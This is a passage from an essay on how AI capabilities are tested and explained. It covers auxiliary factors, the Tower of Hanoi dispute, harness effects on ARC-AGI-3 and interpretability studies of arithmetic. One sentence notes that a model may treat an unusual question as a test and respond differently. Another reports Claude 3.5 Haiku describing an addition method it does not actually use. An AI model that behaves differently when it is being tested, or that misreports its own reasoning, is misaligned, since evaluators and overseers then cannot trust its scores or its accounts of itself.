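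The team therefore let Centaur make all the choices itself in a game with two options. One paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and after 50 rounds the odds swapped. Centaur shifted only weakly to the option that was now better, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama predicted choices less accurately than Centaur but shifted more clearly when it played alone. The choices that the models predicted in this game came from a simple learning program, not from people, so the result doesn't measure how far Centaur is from human behaviour. In a second game, with human data, Centaur predicted choices about as well as a specialised model but did not reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they had more rounds left.

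On a card-sorting task that was not in its training data, Centaur did worse than a specialised model both at predicting people and at playing alone. When the sorting rule changed without warning, Centaur kept using the old rule much more often than people do.

### What unusual inputs cannot rule out

Any finite set of unusual inputs still fits several rules, which is the problem raised by Kripke's quus. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about Centaur in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They gave other language models a written description of a task that psychologists use to study planning. Without any training on the task, some matched people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

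A model may also treat an unusual question as a test and, for that reason alone, respond differently than it would in ordinary use.

The tester also has to think of the rival explanation before designing an input to rule it out. In a 2007 study that Mitchell describes, infants watched a puppet struggle up a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down, and almost all the infants then reached for the helper. The researchers had checked whether infants simply preferred upward movement, but they had not considered that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the scenes with the helper.

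Another group noticed the climber's bouncing in 2012 and varied it. When the climber bounced in both scenes, the infants showed no preference, and when it bounced only with the character that pushed it down, they tended to choose that character. In 2015 one of the original researchers replied that the new puppet shows had made the climber's goal harder to recognise. In 2024, 37 laboratories published a repeat of the original experiment with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper, so the two groups may have been arguing over how to explain an effect that does not exist.

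## When does a failure leave the capability intact?

The researchers who staged the puppet show overlooked an explanation for a success, and it is just as easy to overlook one for a failure. Millière and Rathkopf argue that people who test language models seldom look for explanations of failure. When a model does well, testers ask whether it was right for the wrong reasons, but when it does badly, they tend to conclude that it lacks the ability. Psychologists who study people look for hidden causes in both cases.

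Millière and Rathkopf call the neglected causes auxiliary factors. An auxiliary factor can make a system fail without being part of the ability under test. They describe three kinds:

- The test may add a task of its own. A program that receives its sums in words has to read "fifty-eight" before it can add anything, and it may fail at the reading.
- The test may limit how much work the system can do. Someone who can multiply two three-digit numbers on paper may be unable to do it in their head, and a language model may fail if it has to answer at once instead of writing out intermediate steps.
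- One process inside the system may block another. A program might contain a working carrying procedure and an old table with some wrong entries, and print the table's answer whenever it finds one.

An experimental model by Geiping and colleagues (2025) shows the effect of limited computation. The tester can choose how many times the model refines its internal state before it produces a word. Millière and Rathkopf gave it a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few rounds of refinement, the model's more likely answer was "jars", and after more rounds it was "glow sticks". One sentence with two possible answers proves little, but Geiping and colleagues also found that the model's benchmark scores rose with the number of rounds.

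Nanda and colleagues found one process blocking another in a small transformer that they trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. Even after the model had formed a general procedure, answers it had memorised kept spoiling its results on new sums until further training removed them. Millière and Rathkopf argue that the competence exists even while something else suppresses it, because researchers can isolate the general procedure. This is their reply to the objection that the model's ability was simply fragile at that stage. Even so, anyone who relied on the model's answers then would have got wrong ones.

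Millière and Rathkopf describe a separate error, mechanistic chauvinism, which is dismissing a model's success because its method isn't the human one. If linguists define knowledge of grammar as having the mental machinery they attribute to people, no performance by a language model could count as evidence of it. People are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, so it is reasonable to start by looking for human abilities in models. But they treat the human case as a guide to what to look for, not a condition that a model has to meet. The "second smallest" rule that Claude used for a row of colours is a poor one because it gives wrong answers on other rows, not because a person would never think of it.

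Auxiliary factors can also become an excuse, since every test has some feature that a model's defender can blame. The explanation is credible only if the model succeeds once that feature is removed, and if removing it doesn't also give away the answer. Matched controls are one way to check this.

### Does a model know grammar if it can't answer questions about it?

Researchers who can see a language model's next-word probabilities can use them to test its grammar directly. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Researchers can also quote the beginning of the sentence in a prompt and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A perfect model would give the same answer either way.

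Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two endings ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview"), judge whether a single sentence was good English, and pick the better of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". For each task, Hu and Levy compared probabilities read directly from the model with the results of asking the question in a prompt, which they worded in three ways.

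The direct measurement nearly always did best. The less a question resembled plain next-word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct ones. Part of the gap on questions about a single sentence may come from the scoring, because the direct method always compares two sentences. When the question showed both sentences side by side, every model that had been above chance became more accurate, but the direct method still generally did better. Hu and Levy conclude that failing such questions isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

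The linguist Roni Katzir argued that language models have no gap between competence and performance. People can recover from a slip when they have more time, but a model computes its probabilities the same way whenever it runs, so Katzir thought more time and resources would not help it. Later results count against this. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon made large gains from extra reasoning on the mathematical tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*. Hu and Levy describe a different gap, between the information in a model's probabilities and its ability to use that information when someone asks it a question.

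The distinction matters less to someone who wants a proofreader. A model that writes grammatical English but can't say which of two sentences is wrong lacks the ability a proofreader needs. Hu and Levy's models are also small and old, and none of the questions came with worked examples, which might have helped. Repeating the test on newer commercial models is difficult. OpenAI, for example, stopped letting outsiders look up the probability of any word they chose in one of its GPT-3.5 models.

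#### Unequal help

Comparisons between models and people can mislead when the people get more help. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Lakretz and colleagues (2022) in which people did better than language models on nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". Here "holds" has to agree with "man", and "are" with "keys", despite the nouns in between. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw the sentences with no introduction.

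Andrew Lampinen (2024) gave models a prompt with a few examples, to match the training that people had received. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen. The examples may have taught the models something new, but the training may have done the same for people, so it was still unfair to compare trained people with models given no examples. Comparing the two without help would require testing people with no training.

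### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known dispute about auxiliary factors began in June 2025 with a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg for temporary storage and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there.

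The team took 25 answers from each model at each size. On every puzzle, accuracy fell gradually and then collapsed to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight discs. Near the point of collapse, the models started to write less reasoning, although most were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

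Lawsen (2025) replied the same month, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the tests were at fault. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) Some River Crossing puzzles were impossible because they had six or more pairs and a boat that held only three, and a model scored zero even if it recognised this. The largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles needed longer answers than the models could give, and one model had written that it was stopping to keep its answer from getting too long. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

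#### Which replies hold up?

Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed them from a revised version. The reply about length holds only for large stacks. The table uses Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, and the last column shows what would happen if a model got one move in a hundred wrong at random:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of a perfect list |
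|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically zero |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

A 64,000-token limit rules out full solutions for 13 or more discs, and the revised paper drops those cases too. But a solution for eight discs needs only about 2,550 tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes tests with up to eight discs and a 30,000-token limit, which no answer reached. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came before the limit, and suggests that the models stopped early because they misjudged how many tokens they had. If so, their lists of moves would be correct but unfinished. Shojaee and colleagues instead found wrong moves, typically around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight discs.

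The last column of the table suggests another explanation. A model with the same small chance of error on every move will do well on five discs and almost always fail on ten, so the collapse can happen without any change in how the model reasons. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this with a test that always used ten discs but asked for different numbers of moves. The labels on the discs were in random order, so a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, matching a formula for how small errors accumulate.

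A constant error rate doesn't fit the Apple results so well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs. If that means 95 per cent of its answers were right, it got fewer than one move in 500 wrong. With eight discs, it made its first error around move 40, which suggests a rate of about one in 40. These rough figures suggest that each move became harder as the stack grew.

Some critics had blamed the failures on randomness in how a model picks each token. Shojaee and colleagues removed that randomness from DeepSeek-R1, and its success rate on eight-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzles fell from 18.2 per cent to zero. So random picking wasn't the cause, although a model can also slip when it always picks the most likely token.

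The kind of error matters too. *LEAD* (2026) distinguishes choosing a wrong move from recording a move's result incorrectly. OpenAI's o4-mini failed at the Tower of Hanoi mostly by choosing wrong moves. In Checkers Jumping, another of the Apple puzzles, its failures mostly came from miscopying the board after choosing a correct move, often in long rows of identical checkers. The Tower of Hanoi's discs are numbered, which makes them easier to track. The paper suggests numbering the checkers as well but doesn't test this. If numbering worked, the checkers failures would be largely a problem of notation, which the Tower of Hanoi failures don't seem to be.

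Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. They conclude that the failures came partly from the model's thinking, not just from output length. Their test removes the need for one long answer, but one wrong move at any stage still ruins the attempt, so the test can't distinguish bad planning from slips that accumulate over many moves.

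Their River Crossing results are clearer. Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take nearly 200 crossings. These puzzles have an easy solution. One pair ferries each of the others across, returning for the next, so that no actor is ever without their agent. This takes 99 trips over and 98 back. Gemini had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work. It had little difficulty with boats for two, the kind of puzzle on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues had cited such early failures in defence of their conclusion, but these failures depend on the model.

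#### Knowing the method and carrying it out

The programs that models wrote for Lawsen's 15-disc puzzle show that the models could state the method. They may have recited it, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to measure whether a model can carry out the steps itself, and they object that letting it write code doesn't test this.

The two sides' results fit together fairly well. Putting the method in the prompt didn't help, as we would expect if the models already knew it. They had trouble following a long procedure without a mistake. Whether a model can solve the Tower of Hanoi therefore depends on whether it can run code. The models of 2025 could solve it for almost any number of discs with a tool for running code, but could not reliably solve it for eight without one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025)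 describes a system that, by November 2025, had completed over a million steps without an error, using methods built around the model to control mistakes.

### One model, two scores

A model may also score low because the tester has not found the right way to use it. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it has, through prompting, tools, more computation or further training. A striking recent case involves ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC puzzles, launched in March 2026. It consists of small games with no stated rules or goal. The player has to discover both by acting, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people.

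In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also notes that the perfect score required the adapted setup. In September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on the adapted one.

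The setups differ mainly in what the model remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, struggled to learn as a game went on when the harness discarded its reasoning after each step and dropped the oldest part of the conversation.

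#### Did the adapter reveal an ability or supply one?

There are good reasons to say that the adapter revealed a capability. It gives the model back its own earlier thinking, which contains no hints about the games from anyone else. The gain didn't come from spending more either, since the adapted run of GPT-6 Astra cost $19,000 and the standard run $26,000, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The adapter also makes the comparison with people fairer by Firestone's standard of equal constraints, because people playing the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

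On the other hand, memory is part of what ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test. A player who can keep only brief notes has to work out which discoveries will matter later. The adapter makes this less necessary, so it supplies some of the ability in question if that ability includes deciding what to remember, but only removes an obstacle if the ability is working out the rules of a game.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* separates the harness from the model too sharply. The 62.7 per cent also came from a model in a harness, and no harness would score anything without a model. A score therefore reflects both, and it is useful to ask how much of it would remain if either one changed.

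It is harder to tell whether the capability was already there in a result from Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16 per cent on the test, and it scored 99.95 per cent in Strands Agents' own harness. Strands Agents takes this as a sign of how much intelligence goes unused without a harness, but the harness could also have supplied much of the capability itself. Running a much weaker model in the same harness would help to decide between these explanations. If the weaker model also came close to 100 per cent, the high score would be mostly due to the harness. Removing the harness's features one at a time would show which of them mattered, and whether any were specific to the test's games.

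The standard setup also has the practical advantage of showing differences between models that reach the ceiling in the adapted setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scores nearly eight points higher than GPT-6 Astra in the standard setup, but their adapted scores are almost identical. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomed the compact symbolic descriptions of the games that Astra wrote for itself, but called the robustness of that ability the key unknown. The standard score is a partial answer, since it shows that the model loses some of the ability when it has to manage its memory differently.

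### What do more reasoning and training bring out?

Models often score higher when they can reason for longer. Millière and Rathkopf cite Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), who found that a larger allowance of reasoning tokens raised a model's scores on difficult mathematics and science questions. The model itself did not change, so a low score with a small allowance is weak evidence of what it can do. But extra reasoning hardly helped Gemini 4 Carbon with vision, and models failed on the largest Apple puzzles with most of their allowance unused. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models while using fewer tokens.

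Further training is more ambiguous because it changes the model, and might either make an existing ability more reliable or create a new one. One test is to give the model many attempts at each problem, before and after the training, and count a problem as solved if any attempt is right. If the model solved as many problems before the training as after, the training probably made it more reliable without adding new abilities.

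Shojaee and colleagues made this comparison between reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, giving each the same total number of tokens. Both kinds of model solved about the same number of problems on the MATH-500 benchmark. The reasoning models were ahead on the 2024 papers of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and further ahead on the 2025 papers. Their lead may have grown because the 2025 papers needed more reasoning, although people did better on those than on the 2024 papers. It may also have grown because the models had already met some of the older problems in training. The reasoning models were also ahead on medium-sized puzzles, so training seems to have done more there than turn occasional successes into regular ones.

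Requiring only one success in many attempts is a generous test of capability. A model that is right 5 per cent of the time has a 95 per cent chance of at least one right answer in 60 attempts, but few people would say it can do the task.

Training can also appear to elicit an existing ability when it teaches the model a shortcut, as happened when Jiang and Zhai's prompts accidentally revealed the order of the queue. To credit a model with a hidden ability after training it, an evaluator should therefore test it on items whose answers the training examples could not have supplied.

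### Are odd failures like optical illusions?

A stronger objection to tests with unusual inputs is that a capability just is the ability to succeed in normal conditions, so failures elsewhere do not count against it. This objection doesn't depend on finding an auxiliary factor. The philosopher Ernest Sosa gives a similar account of human competence in *Judgment and Agency* (2015). He defines a competence as a disposition to succeed when one tries, provided one is in good shape and in a suitable situation. A good driver is still a good driver when asleep, drunk or on an icy road, conditions in which nobody expects them to drive well.

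Harding and Sharadin accept any favourable set of conditions, but on Sosa's account the relevant conditions are the ones people normally care about. Sosa's account is therefore a natural defence of ordinary benchmarks, and a reason to discount a model's failure on a scrambled alphabet.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, add that even without such a definition, odd failures are often weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. What they call the robustness strategy treats a model's failure on some variant of a task as a reason to be less confident that it has the ability at all. This inference is sound only if lacking the ability is the best explanation for the failure. For example, models used to miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry", but they received the word as a few multi-letter tokens, not as separate letters, so the failure was more like poor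 eyesight than an inability to count.

People make comparable mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. Nobody concludes from this that people cannot reason about the Bible. Language models made a similar error with an old riddle in which a car crash kills a boy's father and a surgeon then says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. When people changed the riddle so that the mother had died, models still gave that answer. Grzankowski and colleagues offer the parallel as a reason for caution, not as proof that the two errors have the same cause.

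#### The Potemkin village

The same argument arose earlier about image classifiers, after Szegedy and colleagues (2014) showed that adversarial examples could fool them. Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) concluded that classifiers had not learned the concepts behind their labels and had instead built "a Potemkin village that works well on naturally occurring data", an impressive front with nothing behind it.

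Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered training photographs slightly so that a classifier would mistake each one for another class, then relabelled the photographs to match the mistake. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, because a picture of a cat might be labelled as a deer. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got about 44 per cent right on ten classes, where guessing would get 10 per cent. It could have learned this only from patterns that people don't notice but that also occur in real pictures of each class, and the first classifier had therefore been using those patterns too.

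Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They argue that no single scale can rank every system without arbitrary choices, because there are so many possible goals and environments. They expect a system built very differently from a brain to fail at different tasks than people do, including some that people find easy. One absurd mistake would show that a system was far below human level only if all abilities rose and fell together. People also have blind spots, such as optical illusions, that don't count against human intelligence in general.

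Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same reasoning to success. A machine's high score on an IQ test is no basis for assuming it has broad abilities, because the correlations that make the test informative about people may not hold for machines. Their argument limits what anyone can infer from success or failure on a single kind of test, so it gives no general support to ordinary benchmarks.

#### What does the comparison protect?

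The comparison with illusions is a good defence of claims about achievement. If a classifier labels 95 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, mislabelling an altered photograph does not reduce that figure. Someone who will only give it ordinary photographs can ignore the altered ones, as Brunswik would have advised.

The analogy with visual illusions doesn't work for claims about mechanism, because psychologists study illusions to learn how the visual system works. When two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, the mistake is evidence that the visual system uses surrounding shapes to judge length. Ilyas and colleagues similarly used classifiers' mistakes to find out what the classifiers were responding to. Their result refutes the idea that the classifiers' success had no real basis, but it also confirms Goodfellow and colleagues' point that the basis wasn't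 what people use.

The comparison also doesn't support claims about reliability when conditions change. A driver can usually see that a road is icy and slow down, and someone who suspects an illusion can check with a ruler, but a fooled classifier often gives its wrong label with high confidence. Altered photographs are also rare only while nobody has a reason to make them. If a website uses a classifier to block forbidden images, the classifier's reliability depends partly on how it handles images from people trying to get past it, who can search for alterations that work and send as many as they like.

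Defining capability by normal conditions also requires deciding which conditions are normal. OpenAI argues that its ARC-AGI-3 setup matches how it trains its models and how they run in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. For people who use those products, the adapted score is more relevant. A company that connects the same model to software that discards its reasoning should expect something closer to the standard score. Models had to solve the Apple puzzles without tools that many users have. The results are therefore a poor guide to what those users can get done, though the puzzles are a fair test of how long a model can follow a procedure unaided.

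Conditions that everyone agrees are normal may still change. In the shop where no bill reaches 100, the program with the table of sums meets Sosa's standard. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, shopping that costs 80 today will cost just over 100 in eight years, and no one could have predicted the program's failure on that bill from its perfect record.

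## Can examining a model's internals settle what its answers leave open?

Anyone who read the shop's program could have predicted that failure, because its table has no entry for a sum of 100. Researchers can inspect a neural network too, if its developer gives them access, but they find only unlabelled numbers. When a model processes a prompt, each layer turns one long list of numbers into another. These lists are the model's internal activity. Researchers can try to read information from this activity, or change it and see whether the answer changes.

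### Reading the activity and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that reads information from a model's activity. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe how researchers build one for truth. They give the model statements such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", record one layer's activity for each, and label each record true or false. They train the probe on these labelled records alone, without the sentences. If the probe then correctly labels the records of new statements, the layer's activity must contain something that correlates with truth.

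A probe can find information that a model's answers don't show. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024), He, Nie and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen models on pairs such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". When asked which sentence was better, the models scored 56.1 per cent on syntax, barely above guessing. Probes of their last layer scored 97 per cent. The team treats the probe scores as a measure of competence and the scores from the models' answers as a measure of performance.

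That comparison is uneven, because the probes learned from labelled sentences while the model answered the questions without examples. A probe can also score well for reasons unrelated to the model, even when it reads random numbers instead of the model's internals. To correct for this, He and colleagues multiply each probe's score by 2(1 − *r*), where *r* is the score of the random-number probe. If the original probe scores 90 per cent and the random-number probe scores 60 per cent, the corrected score is 72 per cent.

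The correction doesn't show that the model uses the information. A model's activity for 58 + 67 has to contain both numbers, so a powerful enough probe could add them itself even if the model never does. In a real example, a classifier could usually read the current intersection from the Manhattan model's activity, but the model still got lost after detours.

To find out what information a model uses, researchers change its internal activity. In activation patching, they might run the model on "21 + 17 =" and save its activity, then run it on "226 − 68 =" with one component's activity replaced by the saved version. If the model's answer shifts from 158 towards 38, that component carries information that the answer depends on. Ablation, a cruder method, sets the component's activity to zero or to its average. Removing enough of any network will ruin its answers, so researchers also need to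 remove an equally large part that should not matter, as a control.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers could use these techniques to identify the method that Nanda and colleagues' small network used for clock arithmetic. The network placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add on a clock with 59 hours and found that some used a different method.

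The second method, called Pizza, uses the midpoint between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock, 1 + 3 and 6 + 10 both make 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies towards 8, which is on the same line through the centre. Every pair that makes 4 has its midpoint on this line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on. Numbers opposite each other are a problem for this method. For example, 5 + 11 makes 4 and 1 + 7 makes 8, but both midpoints are at the centre, which lies on all of these lines.

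On a single circle, the support that each method gives to a possible answer *c* for the sum *a* + *b* is

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

where *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers. For the right answer, the cosine that both formulas share equals 1. Pizza's support for it also depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are, and falls to zero when they are opposite. In one network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the outputs from each main circle, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

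On a circle of 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. To compensate, the Pizza network places the numbers on several circles in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. Its accuracy was 32.8 per cent with only one circle left and 91.4 per cent with three. A Clock network with three circles answered every problem correctly.

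When intact, both networks were 100 per cent accurate. This clock has only 3,481 possible sums, so there is no unusual input left on which their answers might differ. Unlike Block's imaginary conversation machine, these are real systems, and even checking their answers to every input cannot show which method each one uses. Their confidence does show it, because the Pizza network is less confident when the numbers are far apart on its circles.

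Which method a network learned depended on its width and on the strength of attention, the part of a transformer that lets one token draw on others. Many networks used neither method cleanly. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers on circles by the team's strict definition.

*Clock* and *Pizza* may also be the same method at a more abstract level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that in both, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and combining the groups leaves only one. This description may be enough to determine whether the networks found a general solution, but predicting which sums would go wrong first if the network were slightly damaged requires the more detailed description.

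### How do language models add?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models on arithmetic with numbers up to 300. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, probes could read the right answer accurately only at the end of the prompt, in layers from about halfway through the network onward. The researchers then used patching to identify the neurons that mattered most. About 200 in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the layer's neurons, were enough to produce correct answers.

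The team could match 91 per cent of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron responds when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes the model more likely to output numbers in that range. Others respond to remainders or patterns of digits. For 226 − 68, suppose one neuron promotes answers between 150 and 180, another promotes those ending in 8, and a third promotes those with 5 as the middle digit. Many numbers meet each condition, but only 158 meets all three.

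When Nikankin and colleagues removed the neurons for one kind of rule, accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 points on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. Removing neurons for several rules that applied to a particular sum lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that didn't. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised table.

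This phrase may overstate the contrast with an algorithm. A set of partial rules is a complete method if the rules together always single out the right number. Dismissing it because it differs from school arithmetic would be what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a simpler combination of rules in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model that swaps part of the original for 30 million features, units that are easier to interpret than neurons. They traced how these features influence one another, then tested what they found by changing the corresponding activity in Haiku itself.

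For 36 + 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another looks up the last digits, 6 and 9, and gets a final digit of 5. Together they give 95. So Haiku does use a table, but only for single digits, as children do when they add by carrying.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That explanation matches its answer, as models' stated rules usually did on visual puzzles in Beger and colleagues' study, but it doesn't accurately describe how Haiku reached it.

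The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, and its volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. Haiku used the feature to predict that year in a list of references. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that Haiku uses the same addition table in a context that no test of plain sums would cover.

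#### Work from 2026

More recent studies of Llama found similar sharing. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February, rather than going round a circle of twelve months. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports a finding by Feucht and colleagues that the model uses the same base-10 mechanism for weekdays and 24-hour times. The small networks had only one kind of sum to learn, while Llama's training text required addition in many settings. Llama's reuse of one mechanism therefore fits the reply from breadth, that varied training favours general rules.

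In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared sums written in symbols, as word problems and as Python code. In three Llama 3 models, a small set of neurons was important for all three formats. The researchers then took sums that a model got right in one format but wrong in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions.

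Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats use the same circuit (a set of connected components), and that failures occur when the circuit is in the wrong state. If so, the wording is an auxiliary factor and the ability to add is intact. But the copied activity comes from late layers, where a probe can already read the answer. Copying it may just supply the right answer, so the repair doesn't show what went wrong earlier. Copying from a run on a different sum wouldn't settle this, because it would supply that sum's answer.

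All these language models date from 2024 or earlier, and the studies had them answer without first writing out steps. A newer model that writes out its steps can break a long sum into short ones, so the mechanism for a short sum may be only part of how it adds.

### What do these mechanisms predict for unusual sums?

Haiku's method should work on small sums in unfamiliar settings, if the model recognises that it has to add. It is less likely to work on long sums. The estimate for 36 + 59 has to be within 5 of the true answer, or the nearest number ending in 5 will be the wrong one. For a sum near a million, the estimate would need to be accurate to about one part in 200,000. A model that used only these two pathways would probably get the first and last digits right and some of the middle ones wrong. Lindsey and colleagues traced only a two-digit sum, so Haiku may well use a different method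 for longer ones.

The rules that Nikankin and colleagues found give a vaguer prediction. A neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 doesn't directly help with answers in the thousands, though a rule about last digits might. The team didn't test such sums, and the rules only weakly explained the errors it did find. Sums that Llama got wrong had more applicable neurons than sums it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

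A more complete explanation of a smaller network can show which inputs to test. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add long numbers and found that it handles the digits in parallel streams. They also identified and explained a rare kind of sum on which it did badly. Because the streams are parallel, long chains of carries are an obvious test. In 44,445 + 55,555, the carry from the last column passes through all the others, because each of them adds up to nine. Fewer than one in 20,000 random five-digit sums has a chain this long, so a benchmark of 200 random sums would almost certainly include none.

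### Does a model use the relevant information?

In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) combine probes and interventions into a measure of competence called CALM. They count a model as competent at a task to the extent that its answers depend on the properties that determine the right answer, rather than on properties that only correlate with it.

They tested BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on 14 tasks about word meaning. In each task, the model fills in a missing word that depends on one relation. For example, in "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light", the missing word names the kind of thing a laser is, such as "device". Other tasks depend on what something is part of, or what it can do.

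The researchers trained probes to detect each relation in the model's activity. They altered the activity slightly to change a probe's reading, using the technique that produces adversarial images, and let the model finish its prediction. If the model is competent, its answer should change when the relevant relation is changed, but not when any of the other 13 is.

BERT and RoBERTa were almost equally accurate on average across the tasks, at 30.99 and 30.94 per cent. Their overall competence scores were 0.381 and 0.334, and RoBERTa's competence score was lower on 12 of the 14 tasks. Davies and colleagues suggest that both models may be so sensitive to small changes of wording, such as a singular noun in place of a plural, because they rely partly on irrelevant relations.

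A model whose answer changed after every intervention would score 1/14, or about 0.07, because it would behave correctly only for the relevant relation. If the score is a simple average, a model whose answer never changed would score 13/14, even though it would be ignoring the relevant relation too. The measure also treats the other 13 relations as equally irrelevant, but knowing what something can do may well help identify what kind of thing it is. The models are old and small, so the results illustrate a method more than they describe current systems.

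### When does an explanation stop working?

Researchers have to test an explanation of a model's internal mechanism on some set of inputs, and that set can be as narrow as any benchmark's. Nikankin and colleagues identified a circuit in Llama 3 that accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance, but they measured this on sums the model already got right. Dan Friedman and colleagues use the term "interpretability illusions" for explanations that fit a model on ordinary inputs but fail on unusual ones.

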